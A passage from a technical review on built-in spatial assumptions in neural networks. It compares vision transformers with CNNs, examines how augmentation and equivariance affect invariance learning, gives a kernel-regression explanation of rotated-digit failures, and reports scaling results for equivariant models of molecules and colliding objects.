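Within months, Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020) showed in *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* that the transformer's need for data depended a lot on how it was trained. They trained the same 86-million-weight architecture on ImageNet alone, with heavier augmentation and better settings. At the same image resolution, its accuracy rose from 77.9% to 83.1%. At a lower resolution it reached 81.8%, while a CNN of about the same size, RegNetY-16GF, reached 82.9% with the same data and augmentation.

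They then removed parts of the augmentation one at a time. Without RandAugment, which applies random operations such as rotations, shears and colour changes, accuracy fell from 81.8% to 79.6%. Removing Mixup and CutMix instead lowered it to 75.8%. Mixup blends two images and their labels, and CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another. Neither imitates the movement of an object, so much of the benefit of augmentation here probably came from making the training set harder to memorise rather than from teaching the network spatial symmetries.

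The remaining gap closed when Touvron and colleagues trained the transformer to reproduce the answers of an already trained network, called the teacher, as well as the true labels. A CNN worked better as the teacher than another transformer did, even when the CNN was less accurate. A transformer with 81.8% accuracy produced a student with 81.9%, while a CNN with 80.0% produced one with 82.7%. With the best CNN as its teacher, the transformer reached 83.4%, and longer training at a higher resolution brought it to 85.2%, more than the same architecture had achieved after pretraining on JFT-300M.

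Touvron and colleagues think the transformer probably inherits some of its CNN teacher's inductive bias. Training with the teacher brought its answers closer to the CNN's, reducing their disagreement from 13.3% of images to 10.2%. Some of the benefit could also come from learning from a network that makes different mistakes. Either way, the transformer has no convolution layers but still relied on convolution to learn, because it learned partly from a CNN's labels.

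Convolution still helps when images are scarce. *ConvRoute-ViT* (2026) adds it back to a small vision transformer, which then reaches 75.4% on CIFAR-100, about three points above the best CNN or transformer it was compared with. *Evaluation and Analysis of Deep Neural Transformers and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) compared a CNN and a transformer of similar size (95 and 97 million weights) as the feature extractor in an object detector for satellite and aerial photographs. The CNN led by 11 points on a standard detection score on one data set, and its lead was smaller on a larger data set.

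### One pixel at a time

Patches are the most obvious spatial assumption left in a vision transformer. *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (Nguyen, Assran and colleagues, 2024) removed them by giving the transformer every pixel as a separate token, with a randomly initialised position code. The network therefore starts training with no information about which pixels are neighbours. Like an MLP, it would learn equally well if the pixels of all the images were scrambled in the same way after augmentation.

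| Network | Patches of 2 by 2 pixels | Single pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny, CIFAR-100 | 83.6% | 85.1% |
| Small, CIFAR-100 | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| Small, ImageNet at reduced resolution | 72.9% | 74.1% |
| Large, ImageNet at reduced resolution | 75.6% | 76.9% |

The single-pixel version was more accurate in every case. It also did far better on CIFAR-100 than the ResNet-18 of Bachmann and colleagues, which reached 75.6%. However, the two studies trained their networks differently, so these results do not fairly compare the architectures.

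The pixel and patch networks had the same number of weights, but the pixel network required more computation. A CIFAR image gives 256 patches of 2 by 2 pixels or 1,024 single pixels, and attention compares every token with every other, so the pixel version makes 16 times as many comparisons. When Nguyen and colleagues instead fixed the number of tokens, they had to shrink the image to 14 by 14 pixels for the single-pixel version, which then performed worst. For an ordinary image of 224 by 224 pixels, single-pixel tokens would require about 65,000 times as many comparisons as patches of 16 by 16. Patches therefore save a great deal of computation, but a transformer can learn to classify images without them.

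Weight sharing was harder to give up. Nguyen and colleagues took a standard transformer with patches of 16 by 16 pixels and scrambled the pixels of every image in the same way before dividing it into patches. Each token then contained 256 pixels from all over the image, and accuracy on ImageNet fell from 82.8% to 57.6%. Removing the position codes instead lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points. They suggest that scrambling does so much damage because it destroys both locality and the benefit of sharing weights. A transformer applies the same weights to every token. In an intact image, the seventh weight always applies to the seventh pixel of a patch, so a pattern of weights that detects an edge in one patch detects it in all of them. After scrambling, the seventh pixel comes from an unrelated place in each token, so no single pattern of weights works for every token, a problem that does not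 arise when each token is a single pixel.

The pixel transformer still has a weak spatial assumption built in. It shares weights across positions, so it encodes brightness and colour the same way everywhere in the image. Its design does not include the image's two-dimensional layout or the fact that an object stays the same when it shifts. An MLP does not share weights this way, and it did far worse on the same data sets, but the studies differ in too many other ways to attribute the whole gap to weight sharing.

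### Equal computing budgets

Since CNNs and transformers can both reach high accuracy, it is fairer to compare them using the same amount of computation. Dosovitskiy and colleagues did this with JFT-300M, a data set large enough not to limit either kind of network. They measured pretraining compute in exaFLOPs (10¹⁸ arithmetic operations). With about 50 exaFLOPs, a ResNet reached 77.5% on ImageNet and a transformer reached 80.7%. With about 200, they reached 82.1% and 84.4%. A transformer needed 1,567 exaFLOPs to reach 87.1%, and a ResNet needed 3,306 to reach 87.2%. Across five data sets, the transformers used two to four times less compute for the same accuracy. Putting a CNN in front of the transformer helped when compute was limited, but the advantage disappeared with more compute.

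But ResNets were an old design by then. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) combined improvements previously studied separately, and the resulting CNN, ConvNeXt, competed well with the leading transformers of the time. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Smith, Brock and colleagues pretrained NFNets, another family of CNNs, on JFT-4B, a still larger labelled collection, with compute budgets from 400 to 110,000 core-hours on Google's TPU chips. After further training on ImageNet, the NFNets matched the accuracy that other researchers had reported for vision transformers with comparable budgets, and the best reached 90.4%.

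Much of the transformers' earlier lead therefore seems to have come from the particular CNNs they were compared with. At this scale, the CNNs' extra structure brought neither the lasting advantage that nativists expect nor the handicap that Sutton expects. But both kinds of network have some built-in structure, and the test does not include one without any. It also measures only accuracy, and two equally accurate networks can differ in how equivariant they are.

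### What augmentation contributes

Data and augmentation work together in most of these experiments. One way to separate their effects is to reduce the data to almost nothing. *A critical analysis of self-supervision* (2019) trained CNNs without labels on many altered copies of a single image. With enough augmentation, the early layers learned good general-purpose features from that one image, such as detectors for edges and simple textures. The deeper layers remained worse than those of a network trained with labels, and even large unlabelled data sets only partly made up the difference.

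A single photograph contains edges in many places, and cropping and distorting it produces more variations. Training the early layers therefore requires very little information about the visual world beyond what the architecture and the augmentation provide. Learning to recognise chairs requires more, because cropping a photograph without chairs provides no information about them.

The opposite approach keeps the data and removes the augmentation. *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning* (Moutakanni, Oquab and colleagues, 2024) does this with the training method of DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels. The method takes several crops from each photograph and trains the network to produce similar descriptions of them all. It also hides some patches and trains the network to predict their descriptions from the rest. Normally, the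 method also makes random changes to each crop separately, such as zooming, mirroring, blurring or shifting the colour.

Earlier experiments on ImageNet suggested that such methods lose at least ten points of accuracy if even one of these changes is missing. Moutakanni and colleagues removed all of them except cropping at a fixed zoom and hiding patches. They trained the network on ImageNet-22k (another name for the larger ImageNet collection), and a simple linear classifier using its descriptions of images recognised 84.0% of ImageNet's test images. Other self-supervised methods that avoid most hand-designed augmentation had reached at most 79.3%, although some of them had less data. The approach worked only with a large and varied data set, longer training and careful settings.

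Another of their experiments separates two effects of augmentation, making the training set more varied and pushing the network to ignore the changes. In the "Shared" version, all crops of a photograph received the same changes of colour and blur. The training images were as varied as before, but the network no longer had to ignore those changes to match the crops. The network's descriptions of 16 altered versions of an image were less alike, with an average similarity of 0.64 instead of 0.69. Accuracy was somewhat lower than with the usual method but remained well above 80% on data sets of all three sizes, from about 1 million to 140 million images. Moutakanni and colleagues conclude that the variety matters more than the enforced invariance.

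Enforcing invariance sometimes hurt performance. On a set of medical images not used in training, the version with only cropping scored 82.5 on a standard 100-point measure, compared with 80.0 for the usual method. But on traffic signs, removing the colour changes and blur lowered accuracy by four points.

These results weaken the objection that augmentation is another form of built-in knowledge, but mainly for colour, blur and zoom. The experiment kept only cropping, which is also the operation that most directly trains a network to ignore position. The larger crops were 224 pixels wide, taken from a 256-pixel image, so an object's position could differ horizontally by up to 32 pixels between two crops. The training objective rewarded the network for producing the same output for both crops.

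### What is still built in

None of these networks learned to see without any spatial assumptions from people. The architectures differ as follows:

| | MLP | Pixel transformer | Vision transformer | CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups neighbouring pixels | No | No | Yes, in patches | Yes, in every layer |
| Shares weights across positions | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can tell positions apart through | Separate weights | Position codes | Position codes | Borders and skipped pixels |

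Position codes that start out random are a mild assumption, since they only let the network distinguish one place from another. Some vision transformers instead use fixed sine-wave codes, which are similar for nearby patches even before training. Designers can also add spatial knowledge to learned codes when they adapt a trained transformer to larger images. Dosovitskiy and colleagues computed the additional codes by interpolating between neighbouring ones. They list this step and the cutting of images into patches as the only points where they put in knowledge of two-dimensional structure by hand.

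The MLP experiments of Bachmann and colleagues and the most stripped-down version of DINOv2 both used cropping during training. A stricter test would train a network on whole photographs, each seen in only one position, and then check whether it recognises objects when they move. The β-LASSO network does not meet this standard either, because its training images were also augmented.

Photographers' habits also affect the data, and can make invariance easier to learn. The DINOv2 network that was never trained on the same picture at two zoom levels was still trained on pictures showing dogs at many sizes, because photographers had stood at different distances from them. The same habits can make invariance unnecessary, as with the centred objects in CIFAR-10. They also leave even very large collections with few pictures of upside-down chairs.

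## Whether a learned invariance extends to unseen objects and transformations

A network that has seen chairs only upright must apply what it learned about rotation from other objects to recognise an upside-down chair. If no training object was rotated by more than 90°, the network must extend what it learned to larger angles to recognise a chair at 120°. Researchers have tested these two abilities separately. Ordinary networks have mostly done badly at applying learned rotations to a new class, while small transformers have handled rotations, shifts and changes of size beyond their training range.

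### One digit that never appears upright

Perin and Deny ran their rotated-digit experiment on an MLP, a CNN and a small vision transformer. Ten digits at eight angles, 45° apart, gave 80 combinations, and the training set left out just one, such as the upright 5. They also held out a random tenth of the images from the other 79 combinations, and the networks did about as well on these as on their training images. All three did considerably worse on the missing combination. Training for more than 1,000 epochs did not produce grokking, in which a network suddenly begins to generalise long after it has memorised its examples.

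Accuracy on the missing pose rose gradually for all three networks as the steps between the angles shrank, and they succeeded once the steps were small enough. But a network can recognise an upright 5 because it resembles a 5 tilted by a few degrees, without having learned anything general about rotation.

Another possible reason for the failure is that orientation helped predict the class in the training data. No upright training image was a 5, so a network could treat uprightness as evidence against 5 without making training errors. Similarly, Biscione and Bowers found that their network failed to transfer position invariance from one group of letters to another when each group had its own area of the canvas, which made location useful for predicting the class.

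### Why a fixed kernel cannot carry the turn over

Perin and Deny use kernel regression, which very wide networks approximate, to explain the failure. They take one image from each of two classes, A and B, and rotate both through N evenly spaced angles. They label the A images +1 and the B images −1, then remove one label and use the kernel to predict it.

1. Arrange the 2N images in a ring that alternates between the classes: A, B, A turned by one step, B turned by one step, and so on. An MLP's kernel depends only on the inner product of two images, the sum of their pixel-by-pixel products, and this stays the same when both images turn together. If the two classes are evenly interleaved, the similarity of two images therefore depends only on how many places apart they are. Each row of the similarity table is the row above moved along by one place, which makes the table "circulant".
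2. Any list of labels around the ring is a sum of waves, from a constant wave to one that changes sign at every step. For a circulant table, Fourier analysis gives each wave k a strength λₖ, which measures how readily the kernel produces it.
3. Kernel regression without a penalty chooses the missing label that makes the complete list cheapest. The cost is the squared amount of each wave in the list, divided by λₖ and added up, so weak waves are expensive.
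4. The correct list, +1, −1, +1, −1 and so on, consists entirely of the fastest wave, whose strength is λ_N. If the prediction is too low by ε, the list also contains a spike at one place, and a spike contains all waves in equal amounts. Writing ⟨1/λ⟩ for the average of 1/λₖ over all the waves, the cost is

2N/λ_N − 2ε/λ_N + ε²⟨1/λ⟩.

5. This is lowest when

ε = (1/λ_N) / ⟨1/λ⟩.

The kernel predicts 1 − ε, so it classifies correctly if ε is below 1. Well-separated classes make ε smaller by strengthening the fastest wave, which lowers the numerator. Densely sampled orbits also make ε smaller, because neighbouring images of a class are then almost identical, which leaves some of the other waves very weak and raises the average in the denominator.

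The smallest useful case has two digits, each upright and upside down. Suppose each image has similarity 1 with itself, s with its upside-down copy and t with both images of the other digit. The four waves then have strengths 1 + s + 2t, 1 − s, 1 − s and 1 + s − 2t, where the last is the strength of the alternating wave. The table shows the prediction for the upright A, whose correct label is +1.

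| Case | t | s | Error ε | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar classes | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.51 | −1.51 |
| Well-separated classes | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Well-separated classes, digits that look almost the same upside down | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| Similar classes, half-turn symmetry built into the kernel | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the top row, the strengths are 2.2, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2. Their inverses average 1.99, and the inverse for the alternating wave is 5, so ε is 5/1.99, or 2.51. The kernel puts the upright A in the wrong class because that image resembles both B images more than it resembles its own upside-down copy. With the symmetry built in, s is 1 and two of the waves have zero strength. The average inverse is then infinite and the error is zero, even though the classes are as similar as in the top row.

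Training never changes s or t, so training on B both upright and upside down cannot make the upright and upside-down A more similar under the kernel, which learning the symmetry would require.

### How far the explanation reaches

Real digits do not interleave evenly, so Perin and Deny averaged the entries of the similarity table to make it circulant, a step they justify only by its results. The formula then tracked the exact kernel errors across many pairs of digit images. It also agreed qualitatively with the results of an MLP of ordinary width trained normally. They then combined the predictions for pairs of classes to cover all ten digits, with 13 images of each. The predicted accuracy rose with the number of angles much as a trained MLP's did, and neither curve jumped in a way that would suggest the network had suddenly discovered a rule.

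The theory also covers convolution. A CNN that ended in a fully connected layer generalised poorly to a missing sideways shift, while one that averaged over all positions made no errors (bottom row of the table). The averaging CNN also made very small errors on a missing rotation, although its architecture does not guarantee this. The formula fitted poorly in that case. Perin and Deny speculate that such a network finds similar local details in all rotated versions of a digit. If so, building in one symmetry can help with another.

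That result is slightly at odds with Perin and Deny's overall conclusion that conventional networks have no mechanism for learning symmetries their architecture does not already contain. The conclusion rests on supervised training with small images of digits and on a theory of fixed kernels. They accept that the outcome might differ with feature learning, which fixed kernels leave out, or with a different data set, a deeper network or other starting weights.

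*Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* (2026) studies kernels that adapt during training. The task was addition in finite groups, such as clock arithmetic. The symmetries of the training data were enough to explain and predict whether a kernel generalised. But the result does not settle whether feature learning would succeed in the digit experiment, because any two inputs with the same answer in the addition task are transformed versions of each other, while two writers' 5s are not.

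### Rare classes and missing views

Large datasets usually have many examples of a few classes and few of the rest. A network would do better on the rare classes if it could apply invariances learned from the common ones. Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) tested this on handwritten Japanese characters in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?* The most common character had 4,828 training images and the rarest had 5, and each image appeared at a single random angle. After training CNNs on this data, they measured how much the predicted class probabilities changed when they rotated a test image.

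The networks were much less invariant to rotation for rare characters than for common ones. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied background brightness or stroke thickness instead. Showing the rare characters more often late in training helped but left a clear gap, since repeating an image adds no new angles. In a control experiment, all classes had the same number of original characters, and the larger classes only had more rotated copies of them. The gap remained, so it came largely from differences in the variety of angles within each class.

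In *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) found more transfer. They arranged images in a grid with a row for each category and a column for each viewpoint, and withheld one cell from every row and column. They trained CNNs on a growing share of the other cells while keeping the total number of images fixed. One data set contained photographs of toy vehicles on a turntable, and another contained computer-generated street scenes with five car models seen from directions spanning 90°. Both showed objects rotated in depth.

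More variety substantially improved accuracy on the withheld combinations, even though each familiar combination had fewer images. Accuracy on the familiar combinations fell somewhat. Madan and colleagues also checked that the improvement did not come merely from training views being closer to the withheld ones, a kind of local help that is consistent with Perin and Deny's theory.

The design of the network also mattered. The task was to name both an object's category and its viewpoint. Two separate networks, one for category and one for viewpoint, did far better on withheld combinations than one network that shared its layers. On familiar combinations, the shared network was as good or slightly better. Doubling the shared network's width made little difference.

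Madan and colleagues link the success to units that respond to one category from every viewpoint. They score a unit's selectivity as (a − b)/(a + b), where a is its average response to its preferred category and b is its average response to the others. Its invariance is 1 minus the range of its responses to the preferred category across viewpoints. For example, a unit that averages 0.8 for one car and 0.2 for the rest has a selectivity of 0.6. If its responses to that car range from 0.7 to 0.9, its invariance is 0.8. The combined score is the square root of the product of the two, here 0.69. Typical scores rose with accuracy on withheld combinations. This suggests that such units help, but doesn't prove it, because the experiment did not manipulate them directly.

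Perin and Deny cite this study among those showing that networks get worse on new poses, and its CNNs did leave much room for improvement. But the study is still evidence against the claim that ordinary networks cannot transfer anything. Training on nearly every combination still failed in the digit experiment, so variety across the grid is not always enough.

### Correct answers from separate features

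A network can also classify every rotated training image correctly without treating the orientations alike. *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying* (Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues, 2023) compares MLPs trained on digits in four orientations, a quarter-turn apart, leaving out 9 because it resembles an upside-down 6. One MLP had invariance to quarter-turns built in through shared weights. Another was trained on the rotated copies alone, and a third also had a penalty for giving different outputs to an image and its rotated copy.

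They mapped the pixels that most influenced each answer, rotated the maps back to a common orientation and measured how similar they were.

| Source of invariance | Accuracy | Similarity of the maps |
|---|---|---|
| Shared weights | 94.6% | 1.00 |
| Turned copies | 94.0% | 0.17 |
| Turned copies and penalty | 87.9% | 0.95 |

The MLP trained on turned copies was almost as accurate as the one with built-in invariance, but it relied on different parts of a digit in different orientations. Moskalev and colleagues conclude that it had learned a separate set of features for each of the four orientations. There is no reason to expect such features to work on other kinds of object. When the researchers gradually blended the digits into pictures of clothing, the learned invariance broke down rapidly, even with a little blending. This result does not conflict with the theorem on ensembles, which guarantees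 symmetry only for the average of many networks.

The penalty kept the MLP invariant on clothing but lowered its accuracy. Moskalev and colleagues proved that training a linear network on the penalty alone never increases the network's maximum sensitivity to its input. In their experiments, the penalty made the MLPs less sensitive to changes of every kind, including those that distinguish one digit from another. The study used small MLPs and 10,000 training images, so it does not show whether larger networks would also lose accuracy.

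### Turns larger than any in training

Santos-Escriche and colleagues tested whether an invariance extends beyond its training range. They represented objects such as chairs and beds as clouds of 1,024 points in three dimensions. Their transformer had only about 51,000 weights.

| Transformation | Training range | Test range |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0° to 90° | 90° to 180° |
| Shift, for objects between −1 and 1 | 0 to 1.5 | 1.5 to 3 |
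| Enlargement | 1 to 1.5 times | 1.5 to 2 times |

The transformer stayed approximately invariant in the new ranges. Enlargement was the easiest transformation and shifts were the hardest, both for this network and two others. A similar test on molecules gave the same pattern.

When training and test ranges were the same, the transformer needed only a few transformed copies of each object to learn rotation, shift or scale. Combinations of the three were harder to learn. Santos-Escriche and colleagues suggest this is because a few random copies cover the combined transformations only sparsely, one set of weights must meet several requirements at once, and small errors add up.

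Shears and uneven stretches, which change angles, were the hardest transformations. The transformer remained less accurate and less invariant even with many transformed copies. The difficulty also appeared with artificial shapes such as spheres, rings and linked rings, so the labels did not cause it. The classes of these shapes depended only on properties that shearing and stretching preserve, such as the number of holes.

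Other networks can fail badly outside their training range. Wang (2026), in *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, trained networks to predict what happens next in a scene, using a limited range of orientations and no rotated copies. Ordinary networks typically had 13 times as much error in unseen orientations as in familiar ones in two dimensions, and 17 times as much in three. A network with built-in rotation symmetry had the same error in every orientation, which a short proof guarantees, but in three dimensions that error was still about 0.43, on a scale where predicting no change scores 1. Adding rotated copies that covered all orientations to the training data reduced the ordinary networks' error ratio to between 1.06 and 1.46.

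### What the transformer uses

Santos-Escriche and colleagues looked inside their trained transformers and found a different mechanism for each of the three easy transformations.

For rotation, the mechanism is in the attention scores, which decide how much each point takes from every other. The score for two points with coordinates x and y has the form xᵀBy, where B is a table of learned weights. In the simplest case, B only multiplies by a constant, so the score is proportional to the inner product of x and y, which rotation preserves. For example, the points (1, 0) and (1, 1) have an inner product of 1, and a quarter-turn moves them to (0, 1) and (−1, 1), whose inner product is also 1. A shear that adds the second coordinate to the first moves the original points to (1, 0) and (2, 1), whose inner product is 2. The learned B was not always this simple, but it does not have to be, because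 attention depends only on the differences between a point's scores. In the trained networks, the attention patterns hardly changed as the objects turned.

For shifts, the transformer appears to use one point as a landmark and subtract its position from the others. Points at 2 and 5, for example, are still 3 apart after moving to 12 and 15. In the trained network, attention often concentrated on the same point however far the object had moved, and the output of the attention step tended to oppose the original signal, as subtraction requires. The subtraction depends on a connection that adds a layer's input to its output. Reduced networks without this connection could not both classify the shapes and ignore their position.

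Scale invariance comes largely from layer normalisation, a standard step that subtracts the mean of a list of numbers and divides by their spread. For example, it turns both (1, 3) and (2, 6) into (−1, 1). Some information about size still bypasses this step, but the network learned to produce an attention output so large that this information has little effect.

Santos-Escriche and colleagues trained reduced networks to check that these mechanisms could produce invariance. They did not intervene in the full networks to establish whether the mechanisms cause invariance there, and they leave that to future work.

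### Why digits and point clouds give different answers

Rotating two vectors together preserves their inner product, which is relevant to both the failure with digits and the success with point clouds. An MLP's kernel compares two whole images. To recognise an upright 5 from 5s in other orientations, it has to compare images that differ by a rotation, and rotating only one of two images generally changes their inner product. Attention in the point-cloud transformer compares two points of the same object, which rotate together. The transformer can therefore compute a rotation-invariant quantity before training, and only has to learn to use it.

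The coordinates alone are not enough for a network to extrapolate well. Santos-Escriche and colleagues also trained DeepSets, which processes each point separately and then adds up the results. It received the same coordinates but extrapolated poorly, and for shifts it did little better than guessing. PointNet, which has dedicated parts for realigning an object, did best overall, with the transformer close behind.

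The vision transformer failed with the missing digit, so attention alone is not enough either. Its inputs were patches of brightness values with position codes. A 45° turn moves parts of each patch into neighbouring patches while the codes stay in place, so the attention scores generally change. Photographs of a chair turning in depth are harder still, because they do not give the coordinates of the chair's points and they hide some of them. A network would first have to recover something like the coordinates that the point-cloud transformer received as input.

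The positive result therefore shows that a network without built-in rotation symmetry can learn a rule that generalizes beyond its training examples, provided that the input and the architecture make the right quantities easy to compute. This partly supports both sides of the dispute, because the transformer learned the invariance but people chose to describe the objects by their coordinates. The two experiments also withheld different things from training. Santos-Escriche and colleagues transformed all classes alike, so they did not test a class that was never rotated in training. Their mechanisms suggest that the invariance would carry over to such a class, since subtracting a landmark works for any set of points.

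### Training methods that look for the transformation

Ordinary training may give a network no reason to treat rotation as the same operation for every object, but a different training method might. Some methods train the network to relate pairs of images from before and after a transformation. The pairs show which images belong together, information that labels for single images don't provide. Perin and Deny report that such methods extend transformations, including three-dimensional rotations, to new classes to some extent.

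Zhou and colleagues trained a generative network to produce varied versions of an image without needing pairs. They did not give the network the image's class, so that what it learned from common classes could apply to rare ones. They used its output as extra training images for the rare classes. The network learned to change backgrounds and stroke thickness. Training on its images made classifiers more invariant on the rare classes and improved accuracy on standard sets of traffic signs and photographs with classes of unequal size. They did not try the method on rotation, because they knew of no generative network of this type that had learned to rotate images.

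*Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition* (2026) goes further by training a network to learn the transformation itself as an operator. The operator changes the network's internal description of an image the way a small turn or shift of the image would. Applying it repeatedly gives larger transformations than any in training, and applying different operators in succession gives new combinations. In a small experiment with digits, this allowed the network to classify images outside the training range.

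The method still lacks a theory of how far such operators can be trusted outside that range and which layer they should be placed in. Rotation in depth is again the difficult case. An earlier system successfully imitated it with such operators, but *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition* leaves open how many layers a network needs before it can treat rotation in depth as a repeatable operation.

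## Built-in symmetry and augmentation compared directly

Several research groups have compared built-in rotation symmetry with data augmentation on the same task, mostly using three-dimensional data such as molecules and scanned objects. This data contains the coordinates of every recorded point, so rotating an object in depth is a simple calculation, unlike with a photograph.

### Three ways to build in rotation

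Taco Cohen and Max Welling introduced group-equivariant convolution in 2016. Its first layer uses four quarter-turned copies of each filter, as described earlier. As Lippmann and Hamprecht explain, a filter in a later layer has separate weights for each difference in orientation. A corner filter, for example, could respond to one edge in its own orientation and another a quarter turn further on, and the network applies the same weights in all four orientations. This keeps every layer equivariant, and averaging over the orientations at the end makes the answer invariant. The guarantee covers only the angles in the group, and the computation grows with their number. In three dimensions there is little choice of angles because, apart from the symmetries of flat polygons, the only finite groups of rotations are those of the Platonic solids, such as the 24 rotations of a cube.

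Another approach handles rotations by any angle. Each unit holds a vector, or a more complex directional quantity, that rotates with the input. Adding such vectors or multiplying them by learned weights preserves the symmetry, because 2v rotates as v does. However, the usual nonlinear step, which replaces negative numbers with zero, breaks it. Applying this step to the vector (1, 1) and then rotating by a half-turn gives (−1, −1), but rotating first gives (0, 0). Designers therefore compute a number that does not depend on orientation and multiply the whole vector by it. Higher-order quantities record finer angular detail but take a lot of computation to combine. In a straightforward implementation, the computation grows as the sixth power of the highest order, and a more recent method reduces this to the third power.

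A designer can also keep an ordinary network and first turn each input to a standard pose, for example with its longest axis pointing up. If all rotated copies of an object end up in the same pose, the answer is invariant. In a variant of this method, each point gets its own axes based on its neighbours, so the network receives the same input for a chair leg whichever way it points. The method has trouble with objects with no clear direction. If a tiny dent in an almost perfect ball determines the standard pose, moving the dent to the other side hardly changes the shape but turns the pose around. Lippmann and Hamprecht cite a proof that every rule for choosing the pose has such jumps for some shapes.

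### Predicting how solid objects move

*Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) compared two transformers on simulated scenes in which three to ten solid objects fall and collide. Given the objects' surfaces at two moments, each network had to predict them at the next. This task has an exact symmetry, because turning the whole scene, including the direction of gravity, turns the outcome in the same way. One transformer was ordinary, and the other had internal features that turn, shift and reflect with the scene. They were otherwise as similar as possible, and both moved each object as a rigid whole.

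In the main experiment, both networks had practically unlimited data, and the training budget ranged from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. The equivariant transformer had about half the error of the ordinary one at every budget. For a budget of C operations, the best achievable errors followed the curves

ordinary: 1.03 / C^0.268, equivariant: 0.14 / C^0.236.

According to the first curve, the ordinary transformer needs about 13 times as much computation to halve its error, so a factor of two in error is a large advantage. The exponents are too uncertain to show whether the ratio of the errors stays constant or slowly shrinks as computation increases. The two curves give a ratio of 2.3 at the smallest budget and 1.8 at the largest, and extending them would bring it to 1 near 10²⁷ operations, but that extrapolation is unreliable for the same reason.

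Brehmer and colleagues then fixed the computing budget at 10¹⁸ operations and varied the amount of distinct training data by five orders of magnitude. With little data, the ordinary transformer fell much further behind the equivariant one. Applying a new random rotation, shift or reflection to each example on every pass closed this additional gap, as long as training made thousands of passes through the data. When each example appeared only once, augmentation made no difference, and the equivariant transformer kept its lead. Augmentation therefore made up for a shortage of data but did not remove the equivariant network's advantage at the same computing budget.

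Given more computation, the ordinary transformer benefited more from additional examples, and the equivariant one from additional weights. Brehmer and colleagues suggest that even a small equivariant network does well on objects in free fall because a few vector features are enough to describe them, while predicting collisions precisely takes a larger network.

### When the gap grows

*Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?* covers one task and two families of networks. On a different task, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found that the advantage of built-in symmetry grows with scale. They trained networks on 34 million molecules to predict each molecule's energy and the force on each atom. If a molecule turns, its energy stays the same and the forces turn with it. All their networks pass information between nearby atoms over several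 rounds.

Both studies describe the error as F / C^γ, where C is compute. If two networks have the same γ and one has half the F, its error is half as large at every compute budget. If they differ in γ, the ratio between their errors changes as compute increases. The table converts the measured exponents into more familiar quantities.

| Network | γ | Compute needed to halve the error | Reduction in error with 1,000 times the compute |
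|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules, no built-in rotation symmetry | 0.142 | 132 times | 2.7 times |
| Molecules, vector features | 0.173 | 55 times | 3.3 times |
| Molecules, distances and angles | 0.255 | 15 times | 5.8 times |
| Molecules, higher-order features | 0.403 | 5.6 times | 16 times |
| Solid objects, ordinary transformer | 0.268 | 13 times | 6.4 times |
| Solid objects, equivariant transformer | 0.236 | 19 times | 5.1 times |

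For molecules, the ratio of the unconstrained network's error to the best equivariant network's error grows about sixfold when compute increases a thousandfold. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found the same ranking of the molecular networks when they measured training time on identical hardware instead of counting operations.

Augmentation did not improve the unconstrained network's exponent beyond its single-pass value. The network overfitted when trained for 100 passes on only 1% of the molecules. Random rotations stopped the overfitting and returned γ to about 0.14, the value for a single pass through the full data. The best equivariant network also kept its exponent under the same conditions, so the gap between the two continued to grow. Adding five rotated copies of each example to the training objective made each step take six times as much compute and left the exponent for compute unchanged.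 Averaging the trained network's predictions over rotated inputs improved F but not γ, and a few rotations gave most of the benefit.

These results are the strongest evidence against Sutton's view that general methods overtake built-in knowledge as computing power grows, but they do not show that symmetry alone causes the difference. Raising the highest order of the features from 2 to 4 improved the exponent of the best network, although that network is equivariant at either setting. The improvement must come from something other than symmetry, probably the finer directional detail. The network that uses distances and angles also considers four atoms at a time, which has nothing to do with rotation. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also note that rotations account for only three of the roughly 3n degrees of freedom of a molecule with n atoms, too few to explain such a large change.

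The unconstrained network may also have been a weak baseline. Its accuracy fell with more layers, while the equivariant networks kept improving up to 12 to 16 layers. A better general-purpose design could have a steeper curve.

### Molecular models that dropped the symmetry

Some leading molecular systems do without built-in rotation symmetry. AlphaFold 2, the protein-structure program that DeepMind released in 2021, included a module that respects rotations and shifts by construction. For AlphaFold 3, its 2024 successor, the developers found that the architecture did not need this property. They left it out to simplify the design and trained the system on randomly rotated molecules instead. AlphaFold 3 shows that a system can reach the highest level in this field without built-in symmetry. But because it differs from AlphaFold 2 in many other ways, comparing the two does not show whether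 a version of AlphaFold 3 with built-in symmetry would have needed less data or computation.

Lippmann and Hamprecht see AlphaFold 3 as part of a trend, citing molecular models from 2023 to 2026 that relax or drop built-in symmetry, including an off-the-shelf transformer for simulating how molecules move. Some of these studies suggest that exact symmetry may slow improvement as data grows, the opposite of what Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found. Different training methods may explain the disagreement. Orb, a molecular model without built-in rotation symmetry, benefits from pretraining on noisy structures, which Ngo and Ravanbakhsh did not test.

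*Do we need equivariant models for molecule generation?* (Nowara, Rackers and colleagues, 2025) compared two networks that generate new molecules, an equivariant network and a three-dimensional CNN trained on randomly rotated molecules. The CNN had 111 million weights and the equivariant network only 0.5 million, because a larger one would have taken too long to train. Even at that size, the equivariant network took 90 minutes for one pass through the data, compared with two hours for the CNN. About 72% of the CNN's molecules were stable, against 41% for the equivariant network, but only 57% of the CNN's molecules were unique, against 95%. These results reflect what each method can do with limited training time, and do not isolate the effect of symmetry.

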